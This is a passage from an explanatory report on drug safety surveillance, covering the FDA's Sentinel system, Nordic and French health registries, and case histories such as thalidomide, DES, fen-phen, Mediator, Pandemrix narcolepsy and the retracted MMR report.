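| Too few patients | 3 |
| Too little data on hospital stays | 2 |
| The software cannot do the analysis | 1 |

A shortage of patients was a cause in only three cases. Sentinel has an enormous number of records, but insurers collect them to pay bills, and a bill for a blood test does not show the result. Many cancers take longer to develop than most people stay with one insurer, so cancer accounts for much of the shortage of observation time.

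Even a validated method may not be precise enough for every group of patients. One validated method identifies progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, from insurance claims, and about 90% of the patients it flags have the disease. The FDA still wanted a more precise method for patients with multiple sclerosis, which also damages the brain. The 90% figure depends on how common the infection is. If the infection were ten times rarer in another group of patients and the method made as many false identifications, only about 47% of flagged patients would have it.

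The FDA is trying to fill these gaps by linking claims to electronic health records, so far for about 25 million people. The linked data have helped with one question that ARIA could not answer, which was whether SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs that lower blood sugar, raise the risk of acute pancreatitis in people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers at Kaiser Permanente Washington had developed and validated a way to identify pancreatitis in health records. The records also showed smoking and alcohol misuse, which claims often miss. The analysts concluded that the drugs were unlikely to raise the risk.

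When ARIA is insufficient, the question can go back to the manufacturer, which may take years to answer it. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reported that many studies the FDA has companies do after approval are behind schedule or overdue. If an independent source lacks the clinical detail to answer a question, the FDA may therefore still have to wait for the manufacturer.

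### Did the 2007 law make the FDA act faster?

Critics can point to a February 2026 paper that found no clear sign that it did. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues followed all 560 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 until the end of 2024. For each drug, they identified the first time the agency withdrew it for safety reasons, added a boxed warning (the most prominent kind) or issued a safety communication. The agency took at least one of these actions for 130 of the drugs.

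| | Approved before the law took effect | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 164 | 396 |
| FDA acted within five years | 34 (20.7%) | 57 (14.4%) |
| Median time to act, among those drugs | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

After adjusting for the type of drug and how the FDA had reviewed it, the researchers estimated that the time to a first action was 60% shorter under the law. But the confidence interval ran from 85% shorter to 7% longer, so the difference was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence that the law didn't speed up action, since the data are compatible with a large improvement.

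The drop in the median from 3.1 years to 1.8 covers only drugs that the FDA acted on within five years. If the agency had simply stopped acting in the fourth and fifth years, the median would have fallen even though no warning came sooner. Some warnings do seem to have come sooner, since two years after approval the FDA had acted on about 5% of the older drugs and more than 7% of the newer ones. By five years, it had acted on 21% of the older drugs and 14% of the newer ones. Fewer late actions could mean that the newer drugs were safer, or that the agency was missing harms that take longer to appear.

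This evidence does not isolate Sentinel's effect. The law also let the FDA order companies to conduct studies, and a drug approved in 2010 had been on sale for six years before Sentinel reached full scale. The measure omits ordinary label changes, such as the beta-blocker warning, unless the FDA also issued a safety communication. It also does not count studies that showed a drug to be safe or a restriction to be unnecessary.

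Sentinel data have supported FDA decisions to end safety programs for two drugs. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a dangerous drop in white blood cells, and from 2015 a federal program required doctors to document regular blood tests. The FDA used Sentinel to examine how many patients had the tests and how often their white cells fell. In November 2024 its advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was not needed for safe use, and the program ended in June 2025. The other was a similar program for alosetron, a drug for severe irritable bowel syndrome.

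### Who pays for Sentinel?

Drug companies pay part of Sentinel's cost through the fees they pay the FDA under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The agency and the industry negotiate a letter of commitments for each five-year renewal of the act, and Congress must pass the renewal. Manufacturers therefore have a say in the budget of a system meant to check their products, though they don't control the records or the publication of the results. The FDA publishes the results of all ARIA analyses, along with the code for those that compare risks. Companies can also pursue their own questions through a foundation that gives them access to part of the network.

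In talks on the fees for 2028 to 2032, the FDA reported 784 completed analyses since 2016, which had contributed to 12 label changes, four safety communications and one withdrawal. These actions are few compared with the number of analyses, partly because a single study can involve several analyses and many analyses only describe how patients use a drug. The companies said they expected the FDA to find Sentinel sufficient more often as it matured, and so to order fewer company studies. This would save the companies money, and it would also benefit the public if Sentinel's answers were as good as those from company studies.

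According to the FDA minutes for 10 December 2025, the companies asked for more openness about why ARIA was insufficient, more access to the data and quarterly meetings. They also asked how Sentinel's funding was split between fees and the agency's own budget, because they believed fees should add to public funding and not replace it. The FDA later told them that parts of their proposal were not feasible, and asked only for enough money to maintain Sentinel.

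The technical talks had ended by May 2026, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*. The FDA published the proposed commitment letter on 14 August and is taking comments until 16 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). BIO, a biotechnology trade group, supports the letter. The current law expires in September 2027.

The FDA plans to abandon Sentinel's distinctive design, in which insurers keep their records and run the FDA's programs on their own computers. In November 2025 it told the companies that Sentinel 3.0 would hold all the data on one central platform, where agency staff could run analyses themselves. The platform would include laboratory results and the text of health records, which would address two of the most common causes of insufficiency. The FDA has since published a draft tender for a data broker to provide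 access to the records. It planned to extend its arrangement with the insurer Harvard Pilgrim to keep the present system running until then, according to the FDA's *Intent to Award Sole Source Contract* (2026). The new platform may help the FDA answer more questions, but insurers may be less willing to send their records elsewhere than they were to run the FDA's programs themselves.

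## What can national health registries detect?

Each identifier in Sentinel covers only three and a half years on average, but Danes keep one identity number for life, and hospitals, pharmacies and civil registrars all use it. Researchers in the Nordic countries can therefore follow a whole population for decades. They have mostly used these records to measure harms that doctors noticed first, though data from Australia's registry of artificial joints revealed a bad hip implant without a doctor having to notice it first.

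### One number for life

Sweden introduced its personal identity number in 1947, Finland in 1964 and Denmark in 1968, according to *Cohort Profile*, a description of a Scandinavian research program. These numbers make it easy to join one person's records from different sources, a process called record linkage.

A researcher can use Sweden's national registers to study whether a drug taken in pregnancy harms children. The prescription register shows which women collected the drug and when. The birth register connects each woman to her baby, and the patient register shows the child's later diagnoses. The population register covers everyone else, including children whose mothers never took the drug. Another register links people to their parents, so the researcher can compare siblings when the mother took the drug in only one of the pregnancies. This removes much of the confounding from differences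 between families.

Danish researchers can link health records to social and economic data. *One-year incidence of depression, anxiety, or stress disorders*, a study of heart failure patients, joined hospital, prescription, psychiatric and death records to registers of education and income.

France relies on insurance records instead. Its national health data system, the SNDS, holds reimbursements for over 99% of residents, linked to hospital stays through an anonymous number for each person. It resembles American claims data, except that people stay in it when they change jobs. British general-practice records, which researchers used to re-examine Vioxx, have more clinical detail, often including smoking and weight. But, like American health records, their drug data show only what doctors prescribed, and researchers usually get data from only a sample of practices.

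### Who may query the records

Access to these data is restricted. For a French study of the hormone drug cyproterone acetate, only individually authorized staff of the national insurer or the medicines agency could extract the records. The terms of access also bar researchers from sharing their full data with other scientists, who therefore can't easily rerun an analysis. *Record linkage of population-based cohort data from minors with national register data*, a legal comparison, describes Finland and Norway as among the least restrictive of the countries it covers. Even so, Norway strictly regulates linkage, and some of its registries require patients' consent.

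Manufacturers can use health data without controlling them. France lets companies use its records for approved research but not for promotion, and companies with an approved protocol can use British general-practice data. In a Nordic study of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, a Danish diabetes center and a Swedish statistics firm managed the linked records, and the analysts saw only anonymized data. A manufacturer could pay for a study run this way without holding the records, and it couldn't stop others from studying the same drug.

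Manufacturers may also dispute what others find. Bayer had to answer the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) questions about a French study of Jaydess, its small hormonal intrauterine device. The rate of pregnancies outside the womb was 0.11 per 100 women a year in clinical trials, but the French records showed 0.18 for Jaydess and 0.07 for copper devices. In *PRAC recommendations on signals* (2026), EMA told Bayer to add the French figures to the product information.

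### Narcolepsy after the Pandemrix vaccine

In late December 2009 a seven-year-old Finnish boy saw doctors because he had recently become very sleepy in the daytime. He had been given Pandemrix, GSK's vaccine against the H1N1 pandemic flu. In February 2010 doctors diagnosed him with narcolepsy, a rare disorder that causes sudden sleep and often sudden muscle weakness. In the previous eight years, Finnish doctors had diagnosed only one child under 11 with it. *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy* (Partinen, Saarenpää-Heikkilä and colleagues, 2012) describes the cases that followed, up to 14 by August. Swedish doctors were reporting similar cases, and Finland stopped using the vaccine that month.

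The authorities therefore acted on the doctors' alarm before anyone had measured the risk. They acted too late to protect many children, because Finland had given nearly all its childhood doses by the end of 2009. EMA had asked countries to watch for certain harms from the pandemic vaccines, but narcolepsy was not among them.

Finland's hospital register was about 18 months behind, so Partinen and colleagues contacted hospitals and sleep clinics to count the new cases, and used the register only for earlier years. They found 54 diagnoses in children under 17 in 2010, or 5.3 per 100,000, 17 times the average for 2002 to 2009. The rate among adults had not changed. Fifty of the 54 had received the vaccine, but so had about four in five school-age Finnish children, and the flu had been spreading at the same time.

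To separate these explanations, Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues (2012), in *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence*, followed all 915,854 people born from 1991 to 2005 who were living in Finland. They used identity numbers to link vaccination records from local health centers to hospital diagnoses. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the vaccination database missed only four doses. Specialists read the files of all 71 new patients with a narcolepsy code and confirmed narcolepsy in 67. The researchers counted each child as unvaccinated until the day of the injection and vaccinated afterwards.

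| January 2009 to 15 August 2010 | Unvaccinated | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Narcolepsy cases | 7 | 46 |
| Years of follow-up | 986,195 | 510,874 |
| Cases per 100,000 years | 0.7 | 9.0 |

The rate was 12.7 times higher after vaccination (confidence interval 6.1 to 30.8). At the unvaccinated rate, there would have been about 4 cases among the 688,566 vaccinated children, instead of 46. The excess of about 42 cases is roughly one per 16,000 vaccinated children.

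The follow-up ends on 15 August because a press release from the Swedish regulator put the suspected link in the news the next day. Narcolepsy can go undiagnosed for years, and once parents and doctors had heard about the suspected link, they were likely to recognize the disease sooner in vaccinated children than in unvaccinated ones. The records show that publicity cut the average time from referral to diagnosis from 122 days to 42.

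Nohynek and colleagues also dated each case from the first recorded visit about sleepiness, because parents might wrongly remember the symptoms as starting after the injection. Some bias remained, because a child who saw a school nurse in the spring might have received a diagnosis in the autumn only because of the news. They tried other definitions, including the date of diagnosis, and cut-offs as early as 22 February 2010, when Partinen first raised the question with colleagues. The lower end of the confidence interval fell to 1 or below only when they combined the date of diagnosis with that earliest cut-off, by which time few children had a diagnosis. Doctors had also referred 33 of the children to specialists before the story broke.

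Flu was the other possible cause, since narcolepsy had risen three- to fourfold in China after the pandemic, regardless of vaccination. But only one unvaccinated Finnish child developed narcolepsy between the start of the vaccination campaign and the cut-off. If unvaccinated children had developed it at the same rate as vaccinated children, there would have been about 20 cases.

A Swedish cohort study of the whole population found almost seven times as much narcolepsy among vaccinated children as among unvaccinated children. The rate among unvaccinated children was nearly the same as in Finland. Canada and the United Kingdom seemed to have no such problem in 2012, but researchers later found the link in the United Kingdom, Norway, Ireland and France. *From discovery to licensure, the Adjuvant System story*, a history of vaccine ingredients, reports that GSK learned of the cases in early 2010,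 at about the time that Finnish doctors were becoming suspicious, but still describes clear evidence of causality as lacking. Registries can't show how a vaccine would cause narcolepsy, but any other explanation would need something that raised the risk more than twelvefold and reached children at the same time as the vaccine.

### Hormone drugs and slow-growing brain tumors

The narcolepsy appeared within months, but meningiomas, which are usually benign tumors of the membranes around the brain, can take years to cause symptoms. In 2007 doctors in France and Italy described meningiomas in women taking cyproterone acetate, a progestogen (a synthetic relative of the hormone progesterone), for severe unwanted hair growth. The drug's label changed in 2009, but the only two epidemiological studies included four patients each.

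*Use of high dose cyproterone acetate and risk of intracranial meningioma* (Weill, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used the SNDS to follow 253,777 women and girls who started the drug between 2007 and 2014. It compared those who received at least 3 grams in the first six months with those who stopped after one or two packs. Both groups had a reason to start the drug, so the illness it treats is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

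The heavier users had 69 treated meningiomas, or 23.8 per 100,000 women a year, and the others had 20, or 4.5 per 100,000. After adjustment for age and other factors, the heavier users' risk was 6.6 times that of the others. Among women who had taken more than 60 grams, it was 21.7 times as high. A woman taking 50 milligrams on 20 days a month would need five years to reach 60 grams, so a short study would have understated the danger. A preliminary version of this work had already led the EMA to restrict the drug in 2019.

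Roland, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Use of progestogens and the risk of intracranial meningioma*, asked whether other progestogens also raise the risk of meningioma. They took all 18,061 women in France who had surgery for a meningioma from 2009 to 2018 and matched each to five women of the same age from the same area. To check that the method worked, they included three drugs already known to raise the risk, and it did work, with an odds ratio of 19.2 for cyproterone. To check for false alarms, they included a copper intrauterine device, which contains no hormones. Its odds ratio should have been 1 but was 1.13, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.25. Something other than hormones was probably inflating the results slightly, perhaps because women who see gynecologists regularly are also more likely to have a brain scan.

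Such a small bias hardly matters for medroxyprogesterone, the contraceptive injection sold as Depo-Provera, because its odds ratio was 5.55. But few French women use the injection, so the result rested on nine patients and 11 controls who had used it. *Hormonal contraceptives and the risk of meningioma*, a study using Swedish registers, found an odds ratio of 5.49 with a much narrower confidence interval.

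Pfizer said in court filings that it first learned in 2023 of a possible link between Depo-Provera and brain tumors and asked the FDA for a label change in early 2024, according to Black Belt News Network's *FDA Adds Brain Tumor Warning to Depo-Provera Birth Control Shot*. The FDA refused because it thought the studies did not clearly support a warning for every product containing the drug, but it approved a revised request in December 2025. More than 1,000 women are suing Pfizer for failing to warn them, so the company has a reason to say that it learned late and acted promptly. The plaintiffs cite research from the 1980s linking progesterone to these tumors.

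The bias does matter for desogestrel, a progestogen in many contraceptive pills. A French study published in June 2025 gave an odds ratio of only 1.3 for women who had used it for at least a year, not far above the 1.13 for copper devices. But the odds ratio rose to 2.1 after seven years of use, and the extra risk was gone a year after women stopped. Both results make a real effect more likely.

France's medicines agency, ANSM, wrote to doctors that month and asked EMA to assess the study. In July 2026 EMA decided that women who have or have had a meningioma must not use desogestrel or the related etonogestrel. It estimated one extra tumor for every 67,300 women who use them, a risk too small for any clinical trial to detect.

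Regulators in countries with good registers can also run such studies themselves. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Register-based study suggests a slightly increased risk of meningiomas in women* describes an analysis of more than 3 million women over 25 years. The agency had enough data to assess 12 progestogens and found a higher risk for eight of them. These included some used in intrauterine devices, for which the French and Swedish studies had found no increase. The agency is asking EMA's safety committee to weigh the conflicting evidence.

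### The hip that failed too often

In 2003 DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, introduced the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR), a hip implant in which metal moved against metal. As the surfaces wore, they released particles of cobalt and chromium, which can inflame the tissue around the joint.

The Australian Orthopaedic Association, a surgeons' body, started a joint replacement registry in 1999, and by 2002 it covered the whole country. All hospitals that do these operations take part, and registry staff check the entries against health department data. The registry records which implant model each patient received, which most insurance claims don't. It also records any later operation to replace or remove parts of the implant (a revision), so staff can calculate how often each model fails.

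Dividing revisions by implants understates the revision rate, because recent implants, like Firestone's newer tires, have had less time to fail. Suppose surgeons implanted 1,000 hips, half of them five years ago and half two years ago. Within two years, 40 of the 1,000 (4%) needed revision. Of the 480 older hips still in place at that point, 24 (5%) needed it in the next three years. Dividing the 64 revisions by 1,000 gives 6.4%, but the five-year revision rate is 1 − (0.96 × 0.95), or 8.8%.

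Australian figures in *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* show that 10.9% of ASR resurfacings needed revision within five years, compared with 4% of other resurfacings. In a resurfacing, the surgeon caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it, usually in younger patients, whose hip implants tend to fail sooner. Comparing resurfacings with each other therefore removes some confounding, though less experienced surgeons might still have preferred one brand.

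The registry first reported the high rates in 2007, when no ASR was much more than four years old, and reported them again in 2008. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in August 2010, after Britain's registry had also reported problems. By then about 93,000 patients had received one. The Australian registry sends its findings to manufacturers as well as to surgeons and the government, so secrecy did not cause the delay. Australia's government has funded the registry since 1999, and a 2009 law lets the government recover the cost from the orthopedic industry.

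### What registries miss

Drug and hospital registers generally leave out lifestyle factors such as smoking, diet and weight, although Swedish researchers have used registers to study smoking in pregnancy. French data also don't include the reason for a prescription, so an analyst has to guess it from the patient's age and other treatments.

Registries also miss drugs that insurance doesn't cover or that people buy without a prescription. Roland and colleagues could not study drospirenone, a progestogen in some popular pills, because French insurance doesn't pay for it. Sweden's prescription register omits medicines from stocks kept in nursing homes and on hospital wards, which matters most for studies of the old and the very sick.

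Registries can miss harms that never lead to hospital care. The French studies counted tumors that surgeons removed or, in the cyproterone study, that doctors treated with radiation, but not tumors that doctors only monitored. The joint registry counted revisions, but blood tests later showed that an ASR could be failing in a patient who felt no pain. The registry would also record no failure for a patient who was in pain but too frail for another operation.

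Like Sentinel, registries work best once somebody suspects a particular harm. French insurance data on Mediator, a diabetes drug that damaged heart valves, became useful only after a doctor suspected the drug.

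## When can a handful of patients expose a drug?

Doctors often begin to suspect a drug after seeing a few patients. A case series is a published description of several patients with the same condition and a suspected common cause. It has no comparison group and no count of the drug's users, so it normally ranks low as evidence. *Writing a Case Report or Case Series*, a guide for clinicians, advises against presenting one as proof that a treatment caused harm.

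Some case series have been strong enough to get a drug withdrawn from the market. This happened when the illness was otherwise very rare, the drug multiplied the risk many times over, the damage looked different from that of ordinary disease, and someone asked the patients what they had taken.

### Why ordinary illnesses hide a harm

Suppose a family doctor has 200 patients on a painkiller that doubles the risk of a heart attack, and 1% would have one each year without it. The doctor will see about four heart attacks a year instead of two. Even without the drug, four or more would occur by chance in about one year in seven, and nothing about the two extra patients would look unusual. Doctors who prescribed Vioxx were in roughly this position.

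If a drug's relative risk is R, the drug caused a fraction (R − 1)/R of the cases among its users. At a relative risk of 2, a doctor who blames the drug for a patient's heart attack is wrong half the time. At a relative risk of 100, the doctor is wrong only once in 100 cases, so a few patients are enough to expose the drug.

Acute pancreatitis is another illness with common causes, mainly gallstones and alcohol. Doctors have published hundreds of reports blaming drugs for it. *Drug induced pancreatitis*, a systematic review of these reports, calls much of the evidence tenuous and urges doctors to rule out other causes more carefully.

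### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide as Contergan in 1957. From late 1959, German pediatricians began to see newborns with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the limbs are short or missing. Most of these doctors had never seen the condition before and took each case for a chance genetic defect, according to *40 years later* by Nippert, Edler and Schmidt-Herterich.

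Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, found one case of the malformation in the city's records among 212,000 births from 1930 to 1955, but eight among 6,420 births between September 1960 and October 1961. At the old rate, he would have expected 0.03. Better record-keeping might explain a doubling, but not a 260-fold increase. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, also reported that other malformations had not become more common, as they would have if doctors had just been recording them more carefully.

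The count showed that something had changed but not what. Lenz did not ask the mothers systematically about drugs until one told him that she had taken Contergan, that it had damaged her nerves, and that she had worried about the baby. He went back to the others and found that 14 had taken it. On 16 November 1961, five days after first suspecting the drug, he warned Grünenthal and wrote that it was "indefensible to wait for a strict scientific proof". The company withdrew the drug ten days later, largely because of newspaper reports, according to Lenz's own account in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*.

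William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, could find the drug in his own records because he had written the prescriptions himself. He delivered three babies with similar defects between 4 May and 8 June 1961. EDSITEment's *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*, an extract from a book by Jennifer Vanderbes, describes how the ward nurses noticed that the women who had recently miscarried malformed fetuses were all McBride's patients. The hospital's superintendent had been marking the mothers' addresses on a map, in case a nearby nuclear reactor was to blame. McBride went through his patients' cards and found that he had given all three babies' mothers thalidomide for nausea. Weeks earlier, he had written to Distillers, the company that sold it in Australia, to praise the drug.

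The hospital stopped using thalidomide in June, but a Distillers sales manager thought McBride's theory was preposterous. McBride's letter to *The Lancet* did not appear until 16 December, after the drug had left the British market. He reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken it, compared with a normal rate that was probably 1.5%. The copy of the letter in UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016) gives the normal rate as 15%, which would make 20% unremarkable, but the copy in *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* has "1 5%", which suggests a missing decimal point.

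Larger studies soon confirmed the link, according to a University of Pittsburgh lecture. In Germany, 34 of 50 mothers of babies with birth defects had taken thalidomide, compared with 2 of 90 mothers in a control group. In Sydney, McBride found limb defects in 14 of the 41 babies whose mothers had taken it in the first 16 weeks of pregnancy, compared with 0.24% of 21,485 other babies. The exposed babies' risk was about 140 times as high, so the drug must have caused more than 99% of their limb defects.

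The geographic distribution of cases also pointed to the drug. West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany had none, while Canada had more than 150 and the United States almost none, according to McCredie's *The thalidomide story*. The epidemic ended about eight months after the withdrawal, with the birth of the last babies who could have been exposed early in pregnancy.

Even so, the first known thalidomide victim had been born in December 1956, nearly five years before Lenz's warning, and more than 10,000 affected babies followed. Germany kept no national register of malformations, so pediatricians who each saw only one or two cases could not tell how many there were in total.

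### Diethylstilbestrol

Thalidomide's harm to babies appeared within months, but the harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES) took some 15 to 20 years to appear. Doctors gave this synthetic estrogen to several million pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, and they kept prescribing it after a randomized trial published in 1953 found that it did not work. The women's daughters were healthy at birth, so no trial that ended at delivery could have revealed the harm.

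Between 1966 and 1969 Arthur Herbst, a gynecologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, treated several young women for a rare vaginal cancer called clear-cell adenocarcinoma. Before 1966 the hospital had never recorded a vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. One patient's mother mentioned taking DES while pregnant and wondered whether it mattered, according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018).

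In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971), Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer tested her idea with eight patients aged 15 to 22. For each patient they found four controls, young women born at the same hospital within five days of the patient, and they interviewed all 40 mothers. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 controls' mothers had. UChicago Medicine's account includes one exposed control, but the 1971 study reported none.

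Seven of the 40 mothers had taken DES. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, any seven of the 40 were equally likely to be the ones who took it. There are 18,643,560 ways to choose seven people from 40, and all seven are among the eight patients' mothers in only eight of them. The probability of such a split is therefore 8/18,643,560, or about 4 in 10 million.

This ignores the matching. In seven of the groups of five, exactly one mother had taken DES. By chance alone, she would be the patient's mother one time in five, so the probability of this in all seven groups is (1/5)⁷, or one in 78,125. The matched figure is fairer and less extreme, but chance is still a very poor explanation.

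Neither calculation accounts for bias or confounding. The patients' mothers had more reason to search their memories, but if DES had been equally common among the controls, 28 of their 32 mothers would have had to forget taking it. A more serious concern was that doctors prescribed DES to women who had bled or miscarried before, so the troubled pregnancy might have caused the cancer. But some of the control mothers had also bled or miscarried, and their daughters did not have the cancer.

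A drug can cause nearly all the cases of a rare disease and still harm only a tiny fraction of the people who take it. Herbst and colleagues mentioned evidence that seemed to point away from DES but was consistent with this. Five of the patients' mothers had carried other daughters to term during the same period, and none of these girls had the cancer, though four of the mothers had taken DES. At another Boston hospital, which had treated 675 women with DES, the researchers found only one case of the cancer. They called for more data but still concluded that doctors should not give DES to pregnant women, and the FDA warned against this later in 1971.

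### Diet pills and white heart valves

Leaking heart valves are much more common than vaginal cancer in teenagers, so a drug that caused them could have gone unnoticed for years. Doctors noticed the harm from fenfluramine because of how the damaged valves looked.

American doctors often prescribed fenfluramine with another appetite suppressant, phentermine. The FDA had approved each drug but not the combination, known as fen-phen. In 1996 US pharmacies filled more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs. In May of that year, surgeons at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota repaired a 41-year-old woman's leaking heart valve and found it glistening white. It resembled valves damaged by ergotamine, a migraine drug she had never taken. Two months later another doctor, examining her for a second leaking valve, learned that she had taken fen-phen for 25 months.

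Connolly, Crary and colleagues (1997), in *Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine*, describe how the other cases came to light over the following year. The biggest group came from Fargo, North Dakota, where the technicians who ran a clinic's heart scans had noticed 12 patients with oddly shaped valves. A doctor there checked the patients' records and found that all 12 had taken fen-phen, and in January 1997 he phoned the Mayo Clinic to ask whether anyone knew of a link. In March a former patient who had also taken the drugs told her Mayo surgeon that she had a new valve problem. In April a cardiologist who had not heard of the earlier cases asked a colleague whether there was a known link between the drugs and valve disease.

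Different doctors had prescribed the pills and evaluated the patients' hearts, which may be why it took a chain of phone calls to connect the pills to the heart problems. Nobody had searched a database or advertised for cases.

The series had no control group, but its evidence was stronger than a count of 24 women suggests. One patient had a normal scan, took the drugs for a year, and had an abnormal scan two years after the first. Under the microscope, the valves surgeons had removed showed plaques that appeared "stuck on" to otherwise intact tissue. The plaques were identical to those caused by ergotamine and by carcinoid tumors. Carcinoid tumors release large amounts of serotonin, and fenfluramine also makes the body release it, so there was a plausible mechanism.

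*The New England Journal of Medicine* released the findings on 8 July 1997, seven weeks before publication, and fenfluramine was off the market by the end of the year. Three controlled studies supported the link in 1998, though their estimates of its strength differed.

### Mediator

The French company Servier had been selling benfluorex, a chemical relative of fenfluramine, under the brand name Mediator since 1976. Doctors prescribed it to overweight people with diabetes. About 300,000 people in France were taking it each year when Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, became suspicious.

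Doctors had already published two case reports of valve disease in people taking benfluorex, one from Spain in 2003 and another in 2006. The drug left the Italian market in 2004 and the Spanish market in 2005, according to *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?*, but it stayed on sale in France. In 2009 Frachon and her colleagues described six more patients. Five had high blood pressure in the lung arteries, which fenfluramine can also cause, and one had severe valve disease.

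Frachon, Etienne and colleagues (2010), in *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, searched their hospital's records for every patient admitted with a leaking mitral valve between 2003 and mid-2009. Of the 682 they found, 636 had a cause recorded in their charts, such as a torn valve cord, an infection or an old attack of rheumatic fever. Another 19 had charts with too little information, which left 27 patients with no explanation. The researchers matched each of these 27 to two patients whose leaks had a known cause. Nurses who did not know which group a patient was in then phoned the patients and their family doctors to ask about past medicines.

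Nineteen of the 27 unexplained cases had taken benfluorex, compared with 3 of the 54 controls. The odds ratio is (19 × 51)/(8 × 3), or about 40. The cases were heavier and more often diabetic than the controls, and a third of them had taken dexfenfluramine, a close relative of fenfluramine. Adjusting for these differences lowered the odds ratio to 17.1, with a confidence interval from 3.5 to 83. All three exposed controls had started benfluorex only after doctors diagnosed their leaks, so the drug could not have caused them.

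Such a small study worked because it counted only unexplained leaks as cases, and these are rare, while leaks in general are common. If the 636 patients whose leaks had a known cause had taken benfluorex at the same rate as the controls, 3 in 54, about 35 of them would have been users. In a study of all leaks, these coincidental users would have outnumbered the 19 users whose leaks were unexplained.

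The French authorities cited this study among their reasons for withdrawing benfluorex on 26 November 2009, and it was published the following April. Researchers at the national health insurer also examined the records of about a million people with diabetes and found that those who had taken benfluorex were roughly three times as likely to be hospitalized with a leaking heart valve. That is far below Frachon's figure, but the insurer's records could not separate unexplained leaks from ordinary ones, so the ordinary cases diluted the effect. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* describes a later randomized trial that compared the drug with another diabetes treatment. The trial also gave an odds ratio of about 3, although most of the leaks were slight and caused no symptoms.

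After the drug was withdrawn, it was still unclear how much harm it had done. In June 2010 a small publisher in Brest published Frachon's book about the drug, with a subtitle that asked how many people had died. Servier won a court order forcing the publisher to remove the subtitle, but an appeal court reversed it in January 2011. By then the medicines agency had used the insurer's data to estimate at least 500 deaths. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter.

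Frachon's patients had prompted the right question, but she could not have worked out from a single hospital how many people had died, which was the question on her book's cover. The insurer had held the records all along and could have asked the question her patients prompted at any time after the fen-phen withdrawal in 1997.

### Twelve children and the MMR vaccine

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a report by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on twelve children with bowel symptoms and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents or doctors of eight of them had linked the start of the problems to the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Vaccination rates in Britain fell. Later research did not support the link. In a 2002 study of more than half a million Danish children, vaccinated children were no more likely to develop autism than unvaccinated ones.

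*The Lancet* retracted the report in 2010, after Britain's medical regulator found that it had misdescribed how the children came to the study. The report had presented them as consecutive, routine referrals, but several had come through people who already blamed the vaccine. Wakefield had also received money from a lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's makers.

The report would have been weak even if it had been honest. When researchers choose patients partly because someone already suspects an exposure, finding that exposure in most of them is not evidence that it caused their illness. Herbst avoided this problem by choosing his patients for their cancer and only then asking about drugs.

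The vaccine was also too common for exposure to be informative. About nine in ten British children received it, so one would expect about eleven of any twelve children to have had it, whatever their condition. DES and thalidomide were different because hardly any control mothers had taken them.

Timing misled the parents as well. Children usually received the vaccine early in their second year, which is also when many parents first notice signs of autism. Suppose parents first notice signs in 600 children a year, spread evenly over the second year of life. If nine in ten of the children are vaccinated during that year, for reasons unrelated to autism, about 45 sets of parents will notice signs within a month of the injection by coincidence. A doctor who met twelve of those families would find their stories convincing. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse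 events following immunization* sets out the scale that many regulators use to judge individual cases. On that scale, a reaction is rated only "possible" if the timing fits but other explanations remain.

The twelve children also didn't share a defect that doctors could recognize as new, as they could with the white valves or the missing limbs. Finnish doctors, by contrast, suspected the Pandemrix vaccine of causing narcolepsy, a disease they almost never saw in young children.

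These conditions still apply when the doctor has been right before. In 1981 McBride falsified data to try to show that Debendox, another drug for morning sickness, caused birth defects. Other researchers found no such effect.

### Why the patients cannot supply a rate

In the DES study, seven of eight patients had been exposed, but a worried daughter needed to know how many exposed women get the cancer. Doctors at first feared that the proportion would be high. According to *Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol* (1989), the registry that grew out of Herbst's work later put it at about one in 1,000 by the age of 34. That calculation required an estimate of how many daughters had been exposed, which studying more patients could not have provided.

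The fen-phen series could have misled readers in the other direction, by making the harm look too rare. By a federal estimate, at least 1.2 million Americans had taken the combination, so the 24 patients amounted to 2 cases per 100,000 users. Dahl, Allen and colleagues scanned 5,743 users at a Utah clinic and found leaks of at least a specified severity in 19.6% of the women and 11.8% of the men (*Valvular regurgitation and surgery associated with fenfluramine use*, 2008). These percentages probably overstate the harm, because some people have leaking valves without taking any drug, and users with symptoms may have been keener to have a scan. But the true rate was certainly far above 2 per 100,000, since most users with a leak were unknown to the Mayo Clinic and the doctors in Fargo.

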